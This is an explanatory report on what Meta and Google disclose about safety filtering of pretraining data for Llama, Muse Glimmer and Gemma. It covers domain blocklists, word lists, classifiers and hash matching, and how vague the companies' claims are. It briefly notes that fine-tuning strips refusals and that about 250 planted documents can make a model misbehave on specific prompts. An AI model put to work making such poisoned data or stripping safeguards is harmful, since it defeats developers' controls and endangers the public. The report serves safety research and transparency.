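# What Meta, Google and Mistral disclose about safety filtering of pretraining data for their open-weight models

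## What is pretraining safety filtering, and why does it matter for open-weight models?

Pretraining safety filtering means removing documents or passages with harmful, personal or illegal content from a language model's training data before training starts. Filters can target pornography, hate speech, people's home addresses, child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or text that would help someone build a chemical weapon, and a filter built for one of these will often miss the others. Companies filter data for both closed models, which customers can use only through the company's servers, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and alter. Meta publishes open-weight models under the names Llama and Muse Glimmer, Google under the name Gemma, and the French company Mistral AI under several names. Outsiders learn about this filtering mainly from what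 the three companies publish.

### How a model learns, and what a release changes

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which the model learns from a very large body of text, code, images or audio. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, says this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. The resulting base model has learned much of what the data contained and will continue almost any text, but developers have not yet trained it to answer questions helpfully or to decline them. In post-training, they show the model examples of good answers, reward outputs that human raters prefer, and teach it to refuse some requests. Some also use distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), so the student's knowledge depends partly on what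 the teacher learned.

Filtering therefore shapes what a model knows, while refusal training shapes how it answers. This distinction matters less for a closed model, because the company can also screen requests and answers, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. Once a company releases the weights, it cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports, for example, that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated CSAM.

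After release, the only safeguards that remain are those the developer built into the weights, and fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples, can remove refusals. Citing earlier work, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep Ignorance* that fine-tuning usually lays a thin "wrapper" over abilities that stay intact underneath, so a little more training brings them back. They report that existing techniques for making models resist tampering fail within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer. "Unlearning" methods are meant to suppress knowledge after the model has acquired it, but according to Bengio and colleagues, fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse them. A released base model has no refusal training, so the choice of pretraining data is the main safeguard inside it.

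Filtering makes an attacker's work harder, because the attacker has to find the missing material and train the model on it. O'Brien and colleagues found support for this in experiments with filtered biology text, and they expect the material to limit attackers more than computing power does. They note that one research collection of fairly harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge, with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to make. Filtering does not stop an attacker from putting the missing text in the prompt or letting the model fetch it with a search tool, although a person who can already find the text gains less from the model.

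Bengio and colleagues describe emerging evidence that filtering works better against complex abilities, such as helping with weapon development, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this is because precise scientific facts come from a small subset of documents, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive. If they are right, filtering would be most useful in open-weight models for limiting CBRN knowledge, meaning knowledge that bears on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A claim to filter out knowledge useful for such weapons would also differ from a claim to filter out "harmful" or "unsafe" content in general. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists careful curation and filtering of training data among its priorities for open-weight models.

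### The main filtering methods

According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), the usual safety filters for pretraining data are simple rules that drop particular web addresses or explicit profanity, and they remove only a small amount of harmful content.

The filtering tool that takes the least computation is a list of blocked web domains. The developer discards every page from the listed sites without examining it, which works well for sites devoted to pornography. This does not remove hazardous pages on respectable sites, such as a dangerous laboratory protocol in an open scientific archive, or pages from sites that the list's compilers have not found.

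A word list flags any passage that contains a listed term, whatever the context. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) tested two well-known lists on English web pages. The Shutterstock list mostly matched sexual vocabulary. The other list, a refined version of the HateBase collection of slurs, had "married to" and "of white" among its five most frequent matches. A later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), shows that ignoring context affects some groups more than others. Among sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, the Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people, against 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Word lists can also miss hazardous text that uses ordinary vocabulary or a language the list does not cover.

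Classifiers are smaller models that score each document for a property, such as being sexually explicit, and can take some account of context. The developer chooses a threshold and discards whatever scores above it. A lower threshold catches more of the target but also deletes more harmless text. Two classifiers with the same nominal purpose can give very different results. In the test by Stranisci and Hardmeier, Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, flagged 459 sentences, while a classifier that other researchers had used to clean an open training dataset flagged 2,649. A third classifier, profanity-check, flagged only 35.8% of those 2,649. Developers can also combine the methods. O'Brien and colleagues used a classifier to review only the documents that a word list had picked out, which cut the share removed from one part of their data from 9.36% to 4.96%.

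Hash matching is the standard method for detecting abuse images. Developers can't be given known CSAM to compare against, so they compare hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from each known image. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) reports that its precision is very high, but a watermark or a change of file format defeats it, and *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019) describes such changes as typical of the material investigators see in circulation. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA or Facebook's PDQ, tests whether two pictures are "alike enough", as *Do You See What I See?* (2022) puts it. It finds lightly altered copies, with some risk of flagging innocent pictures. Neither kind of hash detects uncatalogued images or written descriptions of abuse.

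Personal data, which many reports call PII (personally identifiable information), often has a regular format, so pattern-matching rules can detect well-formed email addresses, phone numbers and payment card numbers. The rules also occasionally flag a part number that looks like a phone number, and they miss a sentence that names a private person and describes her illness, because it has no fixed format.

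How much unsafe text these methods miss is hard to measure. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues took 257,210 sentences that had passed all four of their filters (two word lists and two classifiers) and ran Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, on them. Of the sentences it marked unsafe, Llama Guard put 34.7% under intellectual property, 33.9% under privacy and 6.7% under indiscriminate weapons. The four filters target hateful, toxic and sexual text, so they aren't designed to catch any of these categories. Llama Guard's labels can be wrong, though. Two student annotators read 500 sentences for the same audit and would have kept 91.3% of those flagged by Llama Guard or two similar systems, and 88.5% of those flagged by the filters. The sample deliberately over-represented cases where the systems disagreed, so these percentages are not error rates for a whole corpus. The finding that the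 filters leave out whole categories is firmer, because it follows from their design.

### A worked example of filter errors

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 1 billion documents, of which 100,000 are hazardous. Its filter catches 95% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

- Hazardous documents removed: 95% of 100,000, or 95,000. The filter leaves 5,000 in the data.
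- Harmless documents removed: 1% of 999,900,000, or 9,999,000. That is about 10 million.

Fewer than one in a hundred of the deleted documents is hazardous, even though both error rates sound respectable, because hazardous documents were so rare in the original data. The developer can truthfully write that it removed 10 million documents, or 1% of its data, for safety. It could write the same about a filter that deleted 1% of the documents at random, which would leave about 99,000 hazardous documents in place.

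Whether the remaining 5,000 documents matter depends on what the filter targets. A few thousand rude web pages among a billion will probably change a model little, but a few thousand good documents on a rare laboratory technique might be enough to teach a model the technique. Bengio and colleagues stress that the link between particular features of the data and the abilities that emerge is still uncertain. They do report that as few as 250 malicious documents planted in the training data can make a model misbehave in response to specific prompts. The comparison is loose because attackers write such documents for that purpose, but the finding is still a reason to ask for the number of documents left as well as the percentage caught.

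If a filter targets biological weapons, many of the 10 million harmless texts it deletes would be about ordinary medicine and biology, so a developer that wants a model good at science has a reason to loosen the filter. Where to draw the line is also disputed because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, whether a text is harmful depends on context.

Outsiders can't judge a developer's filtering from a bare statement that "we filtered the data for harmful content." They need to know what the filter targeted, what share of that content it missed, what share of other content it wrongly flagged, and how much data was removed. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues examined public mentions of filtering by several leading developers, including Meta, and found none that gave precise details of what the developer had filtered, how, how much, or how it had evaluated the result.

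### Data cleaning that serves other purposes

Developers clean training data for reasons unrelated to safety, and reports often list the whole clean-up in one sentence.

Quality filtering removes badly written or uninformative pages, often by scoring each page on its similarity to a trusted source such as Wikipedia. It can leave most harmful text in place. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested this, counting a sentence as harmful if one of their word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged it. A filter trained on Wikipedia removed 15% of all sentences but kept about nine in ten of the harmful ones. A filter trained on web pages that Reddit users had upvoted removed 45% of all sentences but kept 69.3% of the harmful ones. Both filters kept harmful sentences at a higher rate than sentences in general. They conclude that quality "is not a proxy of safety". The result concerns offensive text, but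 the same reasoning applies with more force to weapons knowledge, because a careful paper on how a virus becomes more transmissible is high-quality text by any such measure.

Deduplication removes repeated copies of the same text. It reduces memorisation, a model's reproduction of passages from its training data, and so gives some protection to personal details that appear many times on the web, but it leaves one copy of each text in the data. Benchmark decontamination removes test questions from the training data so that a model's scores are fair. It is not a safety measure, even when the test is about virology.

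The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing duplicates, scrubbing personal data and filtering "not safe for work" content together in a short passage under the heading of safety filtering. It leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future training runs. A hurried reader could conclude that Beam's developers had removed dangerous knowledge, but they make no such claim there, and they give no error rates or quantities for the filtering they describe.

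### Where the disclosures appear

Developers describe their filtering in five kinds of document:

- A technical report is the developer's paper on how it built and tested a model.
- A model card is the short document that accompanies a model and describes its data, uses and limits.
- A launch post is the company's public announcement of a model.
- A safety report sets out the developer's tests for dangerous abilities and the safeguards it applied.
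- A public summary of training content is a form that the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish.

Developers have been disclosing less detail about filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on English-language models and found that recent ones tend to describe filtering in very generic terms, and that developers seldom release the scripts needed to repeat it. A developer may also filter data without disclosing it. If none of the five documents mentions filtering out weapons knowledge, for example, then the developer has disclosed no such filtering, but it may still have done some.

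## What has Meta said about filtering the data for Llama and Muse Glimmer?

Meta published its fullest account of pretraining filtering in 2024, with Llama 3. For Llama 2, a year earlier, it removed some websites that contained a lot of personal data and chose not to filter the rest. Meta's model card for Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model from August 2026, does not mention filtering of pretraining data.

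### Llama 2: light filtering on purpose

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a training set of 2 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) from publicly available sources, with no data from Meta's own products or services. It reports one step that counts as safety filtering, the exclusion of "certain sites known to contain a high volume of personal information" about private individuals. The passage doesn't list the sites or define "high volume."

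"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" states that "No additional filtering was conducted on the datasets". This probably refers to safety filtering, because the paper also reports more thorough data cleaning than for the first Llama. A figure caption says more narrowly that Meta "chose not to scrub toxic data from pretraining".

Meta's main reason for not filtering the data more heavily was to make the model useful for more tasks. For example, a model trained on hateful posts is better at classifying hate speech. Meta also wanted to avoid "accidental demographic erasure", which happens when a filter deletes harmless text about a group because the text shares words with abuse. Finally, Meta argues that a model trained on less filtered data needs fewer examples when developers later teach it to behave safely.

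The word-list audit by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues supports the worry about erasure. Leaving hateful text in the data may also do relatively little harm, if filtering is less effective at preventing offensive writing than at preventing complex abilities. But these reasons concern hateful and toxic text, and Meta's decision also covered every other kind of harmful text.

The decision also left almost all the safety work to post-training. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that developers should deploy Llama 2 "only after significant safety tuning". Meta released the base models as well as the safety-tuned chat models, and it cannot make people who download a base model follow that advice.

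In the same paper, Meta reports how much toxic text remained. The team ran HateBERT, a classifier for hateful language, on English documents from a random 10% sample of the data. About 0.2% of the documents received a toxicity likelihood of 0.5 or higher. If toxic documents are of average length and the whole dataset resembles the sample, that amounts to about 4 billion of the 2 trillion tokens.

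The method also misses documents that are only partly toxic, because it averages the scores of individual lines. A 100-line forum thread in which ten lines score 0.95 and the other ninety score 0.02 would average about 0.11 and count as clean. HateBERT also wasn't built to find personal data or dangerous instructions, so the 0.2% figure doesn't show how much of either the data contained.

The effect on the finished base models is unclear. On ToxiGen, which tests whether a model produces hateful language about various groups, the rate of toxic output rose from 21.8% for the largest first-generation Llama model to 24.6% for the largest Llama 2 model, but fell from 23.0% to 21.3% for the smallest. Touvron and colleagues speculate that Llama 2 may not beat other models on toxicity because its data was only lightly filtered. They also suggest that the larger dataset or the different mix of sources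 could explain the increases, and their comparison can't separate these causes.

### Llama 3: blocking whole websites

Meta announced Llama 3 in two posts on 18 April 2024. The launch post, *Introducing Meta Llama 3* (Meta, 2024), lists "NSFW filters" among Meta's data-filtering pipelines, along with the removal of duplicates and classifiers that predict text quality. NSFW ("not safe for work") usually refers to sexual or graphic content. Meta said all these pipelines were meant to provide data "of the highest quality", so it presented the removal of NSFW content as quality control.

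In the companion post, *Our responsible approach to Meta AI and Meta Llama 3*, Meta (2024) says it excluded or removed data from certain sources with a high volume of personal information about private individuals. Meta had used nearly the same wording for Llama 2. Neither post mentions removing other kinds of harmful text from the pretraining data.

Meta's Llama team gave a longer account three months later in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a technical report on Llama 3 and its July update, Llama 3.1. The largest of these models trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Under the heading "PII and safety filtering", the team describes filters "designed to remove" web data from four kinds of source:

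- websites that are likely to contain "unsafe content";
- websites that are likely to contain "high volumes of PII";
- domains "ranked as harmful according to a variety of Meta safety standards";
- domains that are known to contain adult content.

This goes further than the April posts, which did not mention unsafe content in general or Meta's own ranking of harmful domains. The stated limit on personal data is also broader, because it no longer applies only to private individuals.

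All four descriptions concern whole websites or domains, so these filters would leave hazardous pages on respectable sites in the data. The paragraph opens with "Among other mitigations", so the team may also have used other methods that it doesn't name there.

The paragraph doesn't identify which safety standards Meta used or explain what score makes a domain harmful. Meta could have used its rules for what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, or written separate standards for training data. Readers therefore can't tell whether "harmful" covers fraud, extremist propaganda or instructions for making drugs.

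The word-list filter appears a little later, among rules for removing low-quality documents. It counts "dirty words" to catch adult websites that the lists of blocked domains have missed. Hate speech or violent content would trigger it only by using the same vocabulary. Because the filter counts words instead of rejecting a page for a single match, an article that quotes one obscenity can pass. How much the filter lets through depends on which words are on the list and how many trigger removal, and the team discloses neither.

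For languages other than English, Meta describes filters for websites that are likely to contain PII or unsafe content. It doesn't mention adult domains or its safety standards again, but it calls the filters "similar" to the English ones and may have just shortened the list. Multilingual text makes up about 8% of the final data, or roughly 1.25 trillion tokens, so any real difference in filtering would matter.

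The team also doesn't say whether the full set of safety filters applied to web pages about code and mathematics, which it extracted with separate pipelines. Code and mathematical or reasoning text together make up about 42% of the final data. At the start of its account of the data, the team says in general terms that it removed domains with large amounts of PII or known adult content, and that rule may cover these pages too.

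Meta published exact settings for other kinds of cleaning. To remove repetitive text, the team deleted lines that appeared more than six times in each group of 30 million documents. The safety passage has no comparable number. Meta could publish the share of documents that each filter removed, or an estimate of what the filters missed, without releasing its list of blocked sites. It may have good reasons to keep that list private, since a list of websites full of personal data would help anyone looking for such data.

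In the paper's safety chapter, the team writes that safety work "begins in the pre-training stage", mainly through data cleaning and filtering. But the "Safety Pre-training" subsection has only one sentence about filters. It mentions "a variety of filters" and gives one example, the filter for websites that likely contain PII, with a reference to the earlier passage. The rest is about memorisation. The subsection adds no new filtering target, threshold or result, and the team doesn't repeat Llama 2's measurement of the toxic text that remained.

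Meta also doesn't explain in these passages why it changed its approach. In 2023 it defended leaving harmful text in the data, and a year later it was blocking sites for "unsafe content". The two positions are compatible if the Llama 3 filters removed only the worst sites and left in most toxic text from other sites. Without figures for what the filters removed, an outsider can't tell how large the change was.

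### Image data for Llama 3

The most specific safety claims in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* concern images. Meta was experimenting with unreleased versions of Llama 3 that could interpret pictures and video. It reports scanning all the training images for CSAM with perceptual hashing tools such as PhotoDNA and with its own classifiers. The classifiers can in principle recognise new CSAM images, which hashing can't.

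The team also removed pairs of images and captions that it considered NSFW, "for example, because they contain sexual or violent content". It blurred faces in every training image, which protects the people shown while keeping the picture. It removed near-identical images, partly for privacy.

These statements are easier to interpret than the ones about text. Meta names the material and at least one of the tools, and says that the team scanned every image. The statements don't include the number of images removed or the error rates of Meta's classifiers. The passages on text filtering don't name child sexual abuse material, although "unsafe content" could include written descriptions of abuse.

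The team believes that reducing such images makes the final model safer "without impacting its helpfulness", but the passage on images reports no experiment to support this. For Llama 2, by contrast, Meta expected filtering to make the model less useful. The two statements concern different material, and a model probably loses less from training without violent photographs than from training without hate speech. The description of the video data lists filters for language, overlaid text, motion and the match between clip and caption, but no safety filter.

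### Llama 4 and data from Meta's own products

Meta followed Llama 3 with Llama 4 in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Meta among seven companies that submitted their own reports for an index of how transparent developers are about their AI models. Meta's report covered Llama 4. The review by O'Brien and colleagues, also from 2025, found no precise details from Meta about its filtering.

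Meta also changed its data sources. It trained Llama 2 without any user data, and said in the Llama 3 launch post that all the data came from "publicly available sources". More recently, on a general page about the data behind its AI, Meta lists publicly shared Instagram and Facebook posts and people's interactions with its AI features. The page covers Meta's AI work as a whole, so it doesn't establish which of these sources Meta used for a particular model.

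The change makes Meta's older claims about personal data harder to interpret. For Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta said it left out sources with a high volume of personal information about private individuals. Facebook and Instagram clearly fit that description. If Meta still applies the rule, it must either make an exception for its own services or clean their content, for example by removing names and contact details before training. Those are different policies on personal data, and the old wording doesn't distinguish between them.

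### Muse Glimmer

Muse Glimmer is a 30-billion-parameter model that accepts text and images and produces text. Meta released it on 10 August 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, alter and redistribute it. In *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model card for a compressed version that runs on home computers, Meta describes Muse Glimmer as "distilled from Muse Spark", a more capable Meta model from earlier in the year.

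In the card's only entry on training data, Meta lists publicly available data, data from third parties and "information from Meta's products and services", and says that outside vendors and its own staff "curated and enriched" the material. Curation can include removing harmful documents, but it can equally mean choosing well-written ones or adding labels, so the phrase isn't a claim about safety filtering. Meta also doesn't specify which products the information came from or whether it removed personal details.

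Unsloth, a developer of tools for running open models, hosts a copy of the card that includes a section on "Train-Time Mitigations". Meta lists three there:

- training on selected examples of safe behaviour, such as respecting limits on the use of tools;
- reinforcement learning, which rewards helpful answers to legitimate requests and penalises violations of Meta's policies;
- training on synthetic (machine-written) data that teaches the model to recognise sensitive information and share as little of it as possible.

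All three shape how the model uses its knowledge, and none filters the pretraining data. The privacy training, for example, is meant to stop Glimmer from passing on a user's details inappropriately, but it doesn't remove personal data from its training data. Further training can weaken the resulting behavior, and Meta offers the full-precision weights "for fine-tuning and research". Meta also recommends that developers add their own safeguards around the model.

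Other companies that distribute Glimmer add little. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* (2026), a page for developers who want to run the model on NVIDIA's service, lists the size of the training data and the methods of collection and labelling as "Undisclosed". NVIDIA didn't develop the model, so these entries show only what NVIDIA could report about Meta's data.

For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta named several kinds of website that it had removed, described a word-list filter and explained how it screened images. The Glimmer model card has none of this, even though Glimmer also accepts images and Meta had more sources of personal data to account for. Model cards are short, and Meta may well have used the same filters or better ones, but developers who rely on the card when choosing a model will find no claim about filtering in it.

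Meta's public summary for Muse Glimmer, which the EU AI Act requires, could also contain a claim about filtering. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a register of these summaries kept by the research group AIAL, lists summaries for Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark but none for any Llama model. Meta may therefore have disclosed something about filtering elsewhere, even though Glimmer's card has no such statement.

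### What distillation does to a filtering claim

Glimmer was also trained by distillation from Muse Spark, so even a detailed description of the documents in Glimmer's own training data wouldn't cover everything it learned from. Meta doesn't specify in the model card which form of distillation it used or at what stage of training, and both affect how much knowledge could pass from Muse Spark to Glimmer.

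Ordinary pretraining adjusts a model to give a higher probability to the word that actually comes next in a passage. One common form of distillation instead adjusts a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next word in the same passage. If the teacher gives a word *w* the probability q(*w*) and the student gives it p(*w*), training reduces −Σ q(*w*) log p(*w*), summed over all words. For a given teacher, this sum is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

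Suppose a developer deletes every document that mentions painite, a rare gemstone, from the student's data, but keeps a page about other gems that includes the words "Among the rarest gems is benitoite". In ordinary pretraining, the student learns to predict "benitoite" after "Among the rarest gems is". A teacher trained on documents about painite might give "painite" a probability of 40% at that point, and distillation would train the student to give it a similar probability. The student would learn that painite is a rare gem, although none of its documents contains the word.

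In another form of distillation, the student trains on text the teacher writes. The developer can filter this text like any other document but has to remember to do so, and a filter designed for web pages may work less well on a model's explanations and worked solutions.

Filtering can still help when a model is trained by distillation. The student learns from the teacher's outputs on passages or questions that the developer chooses, so it may learn little from the teacher about a subject that none of them cover. Filtering the teacher's training data would also help, because the teacher can't pass on facts it never learned, but that wouldn't be enough by itself because the student could still learn those facts from its own training documents.

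Meta had already used a large model to improve smaller ones in the Llama 3 family, where the 405-billion-parameter model helped improve the smaller models during post-training, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. That paper described the pretraining data for the whole family, so its filtering claims covered the large model as well as the small ones. For Glimmer, a reader needs separate information about Muse Spark's pretraining data.

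Under the general information in its EU summary for Spark, the *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), Meta enters "N/A" for "Model dependencies". This suggests that Meta doesn't regard Spark as built on an earlier model, in which case the chain of teachers would go back no further than Spark. But the entry is too brief to rule out that Spark's training data included text written by other models.

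Glimmer interprets images using a perception encoder, a separate component of about 1.8 billion parameters that converts pictures into a form the language model can use. Meta describes the encoder as "frozen", which normally means that its parameters stayed fixed while the rest of the model trained. If so, the encoder was trained on an earlier set of images, and any claim about screening for abuse material would have to cover that set as well.

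The same problem could spread to other developers' models. Meta lists generating training data for other models among Glimmer's intended uses. A developer that does this could filter its own documents carefully and still pass on to its model knowledge that Glimmer acquired from Spark.

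## What has Google said about filtering the data for Gemma?

Google says it did some safety filtering of the pretraining data for every generation of Gemma, but it doesn't disclose in its reports, model cards or EU summary how much data it removed or give an estimate of what the filters missed. The technical reports have also become less specific. In the first, from 2024, Google named two general methods of filtering. In the latest, from July 2026, the paragraph on filtering is one sentence, and the claim about personal data has moved to a later section.

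### Gemma 1 and Gemma 2

Google DeepMind released the first Gemma models in early 2024, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. They handled only text, and the larger one was trained on 6 trillion tokens of mainly English web pages, mathematics and code. In the technical report, *Gemma* (2024), the Gemma team writes that it filtered this data to "reduce the risk of unwanted or unsafe utterances" and to remove "certain personal information or other sensitive data". It says its methods for removing "harmful or low-quality content" included heuristics, which are simple rules such as word lists, and model-based classifiers.

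No later Gemma report describes the methods in more detail. Google doesn't name the classifiers or give their thresholds. It also describes the removal of harmful and low-quality content together, so the classifiers could have scored only writing quality while simple rules filtered out all the harmful content.

Google's stated aim doesn't identify the deleted documents either, because an "utterance" is something the model produces. A developer could reduce unsafe utterances by deleting pages full of insults while leaving all the dangerous instructions in the data. Meta's description of its Llama 3 filters is vague in places, but it does list the kinds of website they were designed to remove.

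"Sensitive data" probably means serious personal details. To check whether the models had memorised personal data, the team used a Google Cloud tool that sorts its findings into three levels of severity. The team called the highest level "sensitive" and the other two "personal". If it used "sensitive" the same way when describing its filters, the phrase doesn't refer to dangerous knowledge. The team doesn't say whether it also used this tool to filter the training data.

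The Gemma team presents filtering as a partial substitute for the screening that a company can apply to a closed model. Because open models lack "this layer of defense", the team relied on other measures, the first of which was "filtering and measuring biases in pre-training data". It was mostly concerned with unintended risks: toxic language, discrimination, false statements and leaks of personal information. The team says that it can't stop people from fine-tuning Gemma for malicious purposes and that stronger protections need more work. O'Brien and colleagues argue that filtering can make this kind of misuse harder, but the Gemma team doesn't.

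*Gemma 2* (2024) covers the next generation of models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. The largest was trained on 13 trillion tokens. The report says the team used "the same data filtering techniques as Gemma 1" and lists the same targets. It omits the sentence about heuristics and classifiers, though that sentence presumably still applies.

The safety section has a new claim. The team "undertook considerable safety filtering of our pre-training data" to make both the "pre-trained and fine-tuned checkpoints" less likely to produce harmful content. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model, so the claim covers the base models too. It comes straight after a list of six kinds of content that Google's policies are meant to keep its models from producing:

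- child sexual abuse and exploitation;
- personal information that can lead to harm, such as Social Security numbers;
- hate speech and harassment;
- dangerous or malicious content, including instructions for harmful activities;
- sexually explicit content;
- medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus.

The filters probably targeted at least some of these six categories, although the team doesn't say which. "Considerable" could describe the amount of data removed, the number of filters or the effort involved. Google's launch post, *Gemma 2 is now available to researchers and developers*, mentions "filtering pre-training data" as part of the company's internal safety processes but doesn't specify what the filtering targeted.

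### Gemma 3

Gemma 3 followed in March 2025. Most of its models accept images, and the largest trained on 14 trillion tokens, with more text in languages other than English. In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google again mentions unsafe utterances and "certain personal information and other sensitive data". It no longer describes the filters as the ones it used before and doesn't name a method.

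The team did add a quality-control step, which reweights the data so that low-quality material appears less often.

The safety section of the Gemma 3 report repeats the claim of "considerable safety filtering" and the list of six categories word for word from the Gemma 2 report. Google wrote that claim for models trained only on text, and it doesn't explain whether the filtering for Gemma 3 also covered the images and many more languages in the new training data. Meta, by contrast, reported scanning every training image for its experimental Llama 3 vision models and named one of the tools it used.

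### How the filtering paragraph changed

Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026 and published the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* that July. The report's paragraph headed "Filtering" has 21 words, compared with 70 for the corresponding passage about Gemma 1.

The table compares the filtering paragraphs in the four reports.

| Content of the paragraph | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
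| Unwanted or unsafe utterances | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Personal and other sensitive data | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but in the later safety section |
| Method of safety filtering | Heuristics and classifiers | "Same" techniques as Gemma 1 | Not named | Not named |
| Data quality | Removal of low-quality content | Only by reference to Gemma 1 | Reweighting | Not mentioned |
| Benchmark decontamination | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, listed first |
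| Recitation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Google calls memorisation "recitation". In the first three reports, the team says it reduces the risk of recitation by "minimizing" the "proliferation of sensitive outputs". The meaning is unclear, but it may refer to removing repeated copies of sensitive text. The Gemma 4 paragraph omits this phrase.

Of the three purposes left in the Gemma 4 paragraph, only the reduction of unsafe utterances directly concerns harmful content.

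Google may still be using its original filters, but Gemma 2 is the only later version for which it says it kept them. It describes Gemma 3's recipe as "similar" to Gemma 2's, and Gemma 4's pretraining as "similar" to Gemma 3's. Those descriptions could be true even if Google had replaced all of its safety filters, because they refer to the overall training process.

The Gemma 4 team is more specific about post-training data, from which it removed examples that show "certain personal information, unsafe or toxic model outputs", duplicates, and examples in which the model misidentifies itself. A reader who searches the report for "unsafe" or "toxic" could mistake this for a claim about pretraining.

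### The safety section of the Gemma 4 report

The safety section of the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* also begins with a list of content that Google's policies aim to prevent. The list now has five categories: CSAM and exploitation, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech, and harassment. The examples of dangerous content are promoting suicide and "instructing in activities that could cause real-world harm".

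The team then writes that, "to mitigate these risks", Gemma 4 underwent "careful input data pre-processing and scrutiny". The only removal the team specifies in this passage is that of "certain personal information and other sensitive data", which it says was meant to prevent privacy violations.

This removal doesn't match any of the five categories. The lists for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 included the disclosure of personal information, but the Gemma 4 list omits it, along with bad medical advice. In this passage, Google lists five risks and says it worked on the data to reduce them, but gives details only about its work on a sixth.

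The new wording also drops the claim of "considerable safety filtering" and doesn't mention base models. "Pre-processing" is a broader term that can cover removing duplicates or converting files to a common format, and "scrutiny" can mean inspecting data without deleting any.

Suppose the web pages Google collected included a guide to making fireworks at home. A model that repeated the guide might break the policy on dangerous content. The report suggests that Google considered this kind of risk when it prepared the data and did some filtering to make unsafe outputs rarer, but it doesn't show that Google deleted the guide or had a filter designed to find such pages. If the guide included its author's home phone number, the claim about personal data might apply, but the word "certain" doesn't specify which details Google removes. Google could also delete the phone number and keep the instructions.

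The Gemma 4 report gives less evidence than the Gemma 3 report that Google filtered out dangerous content, but this doesn't show that Google stopped doing so. The new report is shorter on many subjects, and Google may have condensed the old text.

Google also reports that Gemma 4 produced few policy violations in tests without external safety filters. These results don't show whether the data filtering covers text like the fireworks guide, because refusal training could produce the same low rate in a model that had learned from that guide.

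### Three standing items in the model cards

Google's model cards list the filtering more clearly than its technical reports do. The cards for two versions of a 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 model, *gemma 3 270m* and *gemma 3 270m it*, have a section on data preprocessing with three items:

- **CSAM filtering.** "Rigorous" filtering "was applied at multiple stages in the data preparation process" to ensure that the data excluded "harmful and illegal content".
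- **Sensitive data filtering.** Google used "automated techniques" to filter out "certain personal information and other sensitive data".
- **Additional methods.** The whole entry reads: "Filtering based on content quality and safety in line with our policies."

In the Gemma 4 card, Google DeepMind repeats all three items word for word.

The first item, on child sexual abuse material, is the firmest claim in any of these documents about removing a particular kind of harmful content. It appears only in the model card. The technical reports mention child sexual abuse only as something the models should not produce. "Multiple stages" suggests more than one check, for example one when Google collects the data and another before training begins. But Google doesn't identify the stages, name a tool or say whether it screened pictures, written descriptions or both.

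The second item predates the cards. *Gemma* included almost the same sentence in 2024, about models that read only text. Google also trained Gemma 4 on images and recordings, where personal data can include faces, voices and photographed letters. Filters that look for patterns in text would miss most of these. Meta said it blurred faces in its Llama 3 training images, but Google's item doesn't mention faces or voices.

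The last of the three items comes closest to a general claim about harmful content. It combines safety with quality, and the policies it seems to refer to are rules about what a model may say. Applying such rules to training data requires further decisions, such as whether a policy against hate speech means deleting a history book that quotes a racist speech. The policies can also change while the item's wording stays the same, as the lists in the Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 reports show.

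Google doesn't give a threshold, an error rate or the amount of data removed for any of the three items. The only detail it gives about method is that it used automated techniques for sensitive data, and any filter that processes trillions of tokens would be automated. The Gemma 4 card doesn't add any of the missing details.

### The EU summary for Gemma 4

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models*, dated 31 July 2026, covers "the Gemma 4 family of models". Under "Removal of illegal content", Google writes that its data processing "included techniques such as safety filtering" and that this process "may involve" filtering out irrelevant or harmful content, including content that is "pornographic, violent, or violative of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) laws".

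In the first of these sentences, Google plainly claims that safety filtering took place. The second is indefinite about what the filters removed, because "may involve" would be true whether Google had removed all three kinds of content or none of them. Google gives nearly the same description in an earlier answer about publishers' copyright opt-outs, so the answer on illegal content adds almost nothing.

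The Gemma 4 card says that CSAM filtering "was applied", while the summary only allows for the possibility. The two documents don't contradict each other, but the card is better evidence that the filtering happened because its claim is definite. Oddly, Google made the weaker statement in the document that the law requires.

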